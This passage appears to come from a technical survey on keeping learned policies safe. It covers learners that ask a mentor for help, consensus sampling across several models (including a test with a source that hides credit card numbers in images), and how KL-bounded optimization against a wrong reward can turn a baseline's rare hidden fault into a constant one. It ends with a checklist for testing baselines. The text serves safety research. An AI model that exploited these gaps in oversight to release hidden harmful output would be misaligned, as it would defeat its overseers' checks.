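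Real people won't match any candidate exactly, and the designer has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$. The exact method also takes far too much computation to use with a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is good reason to think the group covers every plausible account of the person.

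Some strong assumption is unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that without further assumptions, a learner that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This holds even if its mentor could always avoid one and the learner can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) keep the assumption about similar situations and add others that are standard in online learning theory, including that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class. Their learner asks when a situation is unfamiliar. Both the number of questions and the total shortfall from the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when mistakes are permanent. But with $n$ features per situation,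 the shortfall bound grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Over a million steps, leaving out constants, the bound is about 32,000 for one feature and 530,000 for ten.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that people can run today. The method draws a response from one of $k$ models chosen at random, then decides whether to accept it. The acceptance probability is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give the response, divided by the average of all $k$ probabilities. After $R$ rejections, the method gives no answer. The chance of a harmful response is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are. Suppose one of three models gives a harmful response 30% of the time and the other two each give it once in a million times. With $s=2$ and $R=4$, the method returns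 that response at most four times in a million.

Kalai and colleagues tested this on images, using three sources, one of which produced pictures containing a hidden credit card number. Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none in 30 prompts, and at $R=4$ it always gave an answer. Long text is harder because even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same long response, in which case the method would rarely answer. Models that share a fault can also assign similar probabilities to a harmful response, which the method could then release.

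### When the trusted policy is itself harmful

A policy that is no worse than a harmful baseline can still have all of the baseline's faults, so Galesloot and colleagues shield the baseline before SPIBB copies it. The pessimistic imitator rules out only actions the person would never take, so it can still repeat the person's occasional bad ones. Plaut and colleagues likewise measure the learner against its mentor, whether the mentor is good or bad.

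Optimizing a wrong reward can make a rare fault in the baseline common. Raising a harmful behavior from 0.1% of responses to 10% can require a KL divergence of only 0.37 nats from the baseline. Testing the baseline beforehand may not reveal the fault. If $n$ independent responses include no harmful ones, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is still about $3/n$. The table shows how much a given KL budget could increase the frequency of a behavior that starts at that rate.

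| Harmless responses in the test | Rate still possible | Highest rate within 1 nat | KL needed to do it always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27% | 5.8 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 18% | 8.1 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 11% | 12.7 nats |

Even if a baseline gives a million harmless responses in testing, it could still have a harmful behavior too rare to appear among them, and a policy trained with a KL budget of 20 nats could produce that behavior every time. Capping the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the baseline's would keep the behavior rare.

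### What to check before relying on a baseline

1. Decide whether the trust belongs to a person, a group or a tested model. If it belongs to people, treat the fitted model as an estimate of them.
2. Run the fitted baseline by itself and compare its results with the original policy's. In the helicopter task, this would have shown at once that the estimate was much worse.
3. Fit the baseline again on different halves of the log, dividing it by trajectory or by patient. Where the two versions disagree, defer to the person or collect more data.
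4. Give the baseline situations unlike its data. Its uncertainty should grow. If it shrinks, expect the penalty to explode. If it grows, don't count on the penalty to prevent harm there.
5. Write out examples of the worst plausible behavior and compute the baseline's log-probability for each whole episode. A low probability for one wording proves little, because many wordings can express the same behavior.
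6. Train a test copy, in a setting where it can do no harm, to produce the harmful behavior under the planned penalty. If it succeeds, the penalty alone can't prevent that behavior. If it fails, a better search might still succeed.
7. Set a separate limit on each serious harm in absolute terms, such as the number of low-blood-sugar episodes per month, and decide who answers when the policy asks for help.
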